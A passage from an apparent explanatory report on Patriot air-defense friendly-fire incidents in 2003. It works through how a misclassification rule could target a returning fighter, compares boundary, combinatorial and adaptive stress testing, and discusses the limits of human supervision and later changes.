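| Condition | Limit for an "anti-radiation missile" | Returning fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At least 220 m/s | 230 m/s |
| Descent angle | At least 3° | 3.5° |
| Course | Within 10° of a line straight to the battery | 8° |
| Distance | No more than 45 km | 40 km |
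| IFF | No valid reply | Transponder dead |

If a track meets the conditions for 10 seconds, the system labels it an anti-radiation missile. In automatic mode, it fires if the track still meets them 20 seconds later.

The fighter is friendly and will pass about 5.6 kilometers to one side of the battery. It does not meet the rule in level flight, but does as soon as it begins to descend toward its base.

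| Time after the descent begins | Course relative to the battery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 8.0° | The fighter meets all five conditions |
| 10 seconds | 8.5° | The system labels it an anti-radiation missile |
| 30 seconds | 9.7° | Automatic mode fires |
| 35 seconds | 10.0° | The fighter is about to leave the rule's limits |

The fighter flies straight but not exactly toward the battery, so the angle between its course and the direction of the battery grows as it gets closer. Five seconds after the launch, it no longer meets the rule. If the pilot had begun the descent six seconds later, the fighter would have met the rule for only 29 seconds, and the system would not have fired. A crew in semi-automatic mode could also have saved the fighter by waiting, much as the British inquiry thought a delay might have saved the Tornado.

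Narrower limits would help too. If the enemy's slowest anti-radiation missile flies at 500 meters per second, commanders could raise the rule's minimum speed to 400 and exclude most returning fighters. But the enemy may have a slower missile that intelligence has missed, so testers should run the narrower rule against both the fighter and a slow missile.

### Three ways to find such cases

Boundary testing uses values at each limit of a rule. Testers could start with the fighter just inside every limit, then change one of the four numerical values at a time, first to its exact limit and then just outside it. That makes nine cases, and restoring the IFF reply makes ten. Testing every combination of these values would take 162 cases. The two time limits need to be tested the same way, because six seconds determined the result in the example.

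Testers have to base the expected result on what the object really is. If they base it on the classification rule instead, the software passes even when it labels a fighter a missile, as long as the fighter meets the rule's criteria for a missile. Patriot would have passed such a test with the Tornado, because its software seems to have applied the programmed criteria correctly.

Combinatorial testing is a way to find faults that cause harm only in combination. Suppose testers list ten possible faults, including a dead transponder, missing codes and a lost data link. There are 1,024 possible combinations, including the one with no faults, and 176 of them have three faults or fewer. A well-designed test can include every on-off combination of any three of the ten faults in as few as 12 runs, few enough to carry out with real crews. However, a typical run then contains about five faults, so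 a failure is hard to trace to its cause, and one fault can hide the effect of another.

This method could have reproduced the Tornado's dead transponder, missing codes and poor communications. It might have missed the F/A-18 case, because that depended on an order given while the launchers were on standby and the system was in automatic mode. Commanders had introduced that arrangement as a precaution, so testers would have had little reason to list it as a fault. The sequence of events also mattered, and a list of faults marked on or off does not record it.

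**Adaptive stress testing**, the automated search that engineers developed on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, could work as follows for an air defense:

1. At each moment of a run, the search software chooses the disturbances, such as a turn, a radar error or a missed IFF reply.
2. It adds the logarithm of each disturbance's probability to a score, so that unlikely events lower the score.
3. It adds a large bonus if the battery fires at a benign aircraft. If not, it subtracts a penalty that depends on how far the run was from a launch.
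4. It adjusts its choices to get a higher score, and repeats the process thousands of times.

The penalty guides the search toward a failure before the search has found one. Suppose the invented rule fires at a fighter with a dead transponder in one flight in 100,000, and at a fighter whose working transponder misses every query for 30 seconds in one flight in 10 million. The search would favor the first failure because it is 100 times as likely. In 20,000 runs of ordinary simulated traffic, testers would have about an 18 percent chance of seeing that first failure at least once.

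| Method | Cases in these examples | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary testing | 10, or 162 for all combinations | Limits that testers do not know about |
| Combinatorial testing | 176, or 12 combined runs | Unlisted faults, and the order and timing of events |
| Adaptive stress testing | Thousands of simulated runs | Anything missing from the simulator or given the wrong probability |

None of these methods would find a false track caused by two radars if the simulator contained only one. Testers could use boundary values and combined faults to find weak points, search around them in simulation, and repeat the worst cases on real equipment with a crew.

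Before the shootdowns, operational testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons quoted in *Machine Failing*. But nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which users try a system only after its basic design has become too expensive to change.

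### How much protection a human adds

The Defense Science Board mainly recommended giving operators more involvement and control. An Army briefing on lessons from the war similarly recommended operating Patriot manually, according to Government Executive. More operator control would have helped in the F-16 incident if the crew had left the system unattended. It might not have saved the Tornado, because that crew chose to fire after seeing the wrong label.

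Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a highly automated weapon. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and they take time to understand a situation that a computer has been handling. In 2004, an Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its operating mode.

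He had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army nevertheless reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training after the Gulf War. The training relied heavily on rote drills, so a crew could learn the correct firing procedure without learning when to doubt the computer. According to the Army briefing, crews had also focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

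Hawley's argument rests on long experience and research on automation in other fields, and it fits what happened in 2003. But he does not measure how often Patriot crews stop a wrong engagement. He wants crews to practice difficult cases until they know when to trust the computer. *Machine Failing* is more pessimistic about training and argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Such practice could help only if the crew has some evidence that the computer lacks, such as a call from another unit.

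Testers can give a crew some wrong recommendations to measure how much protection its review adds. Suppose the computer recommends 400 engagements, 40 of them against friendly aircraft. If the crew approves 36 of those 40, its review prevents only 4 wrongful engagements, or 10 percent. If it also rejects 18 of the 360 correct recommendations, it fails to engage 18 attackers. A test with only correct recommendations would reveal the missed attackers but not the wrongful approvals.

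If one in ten recommendations in a test is wrong, the crew will soon become suspicious, which may not happen during a real deployment. Testers should therefore also run long, quiet watches with a single wrong recommendation near the end, at a time the crew cannot predict. According to *Machine Failing*, a 1988 General Accounting Office report found that crews in Aegis tests could work out the general direction, timing and type of the simulated threats.

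Adding human control can also create new faults. Commanders put launchers on standby so that people could check a target before firing, but the tactical director did not know or had forgotten what his order would do in automatic mode. Tests of a new safeguard should therefore include ambiguous orders and crews who misunderstand the current mode.

### Changes since 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley considered it impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask. Patriot units had no more Iraqi missiles to engage, so the restriction went untested during the war. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

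The Army also changed Patriot's software, displays and procedures. It increased oversight of firing decisions and began training crews on cases like those of 2003. Crews now learn that the system can be wrong and learn how to question its labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

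The RAF planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry also recommended an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures address the Tornado's undetected fault, but they would not prevent a false missile track like the one in the F/A-18 case.

Public test evidence since then is not reassuring. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for. He does not give an error rate or name the software versions. DOT&E's public reports also describe misclassified targets in ground tests in late 2008. The live targets in the 2017 tests were all missiles. The classified results may show a lower error rate, but outsiders cannot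 confirm it.

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 does not fill this gap. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the generally accepted cause, but it is still unclear who fired. Unless investigators show that a Patriot shot down the aircraft, the case is not evidence about the system's current software.
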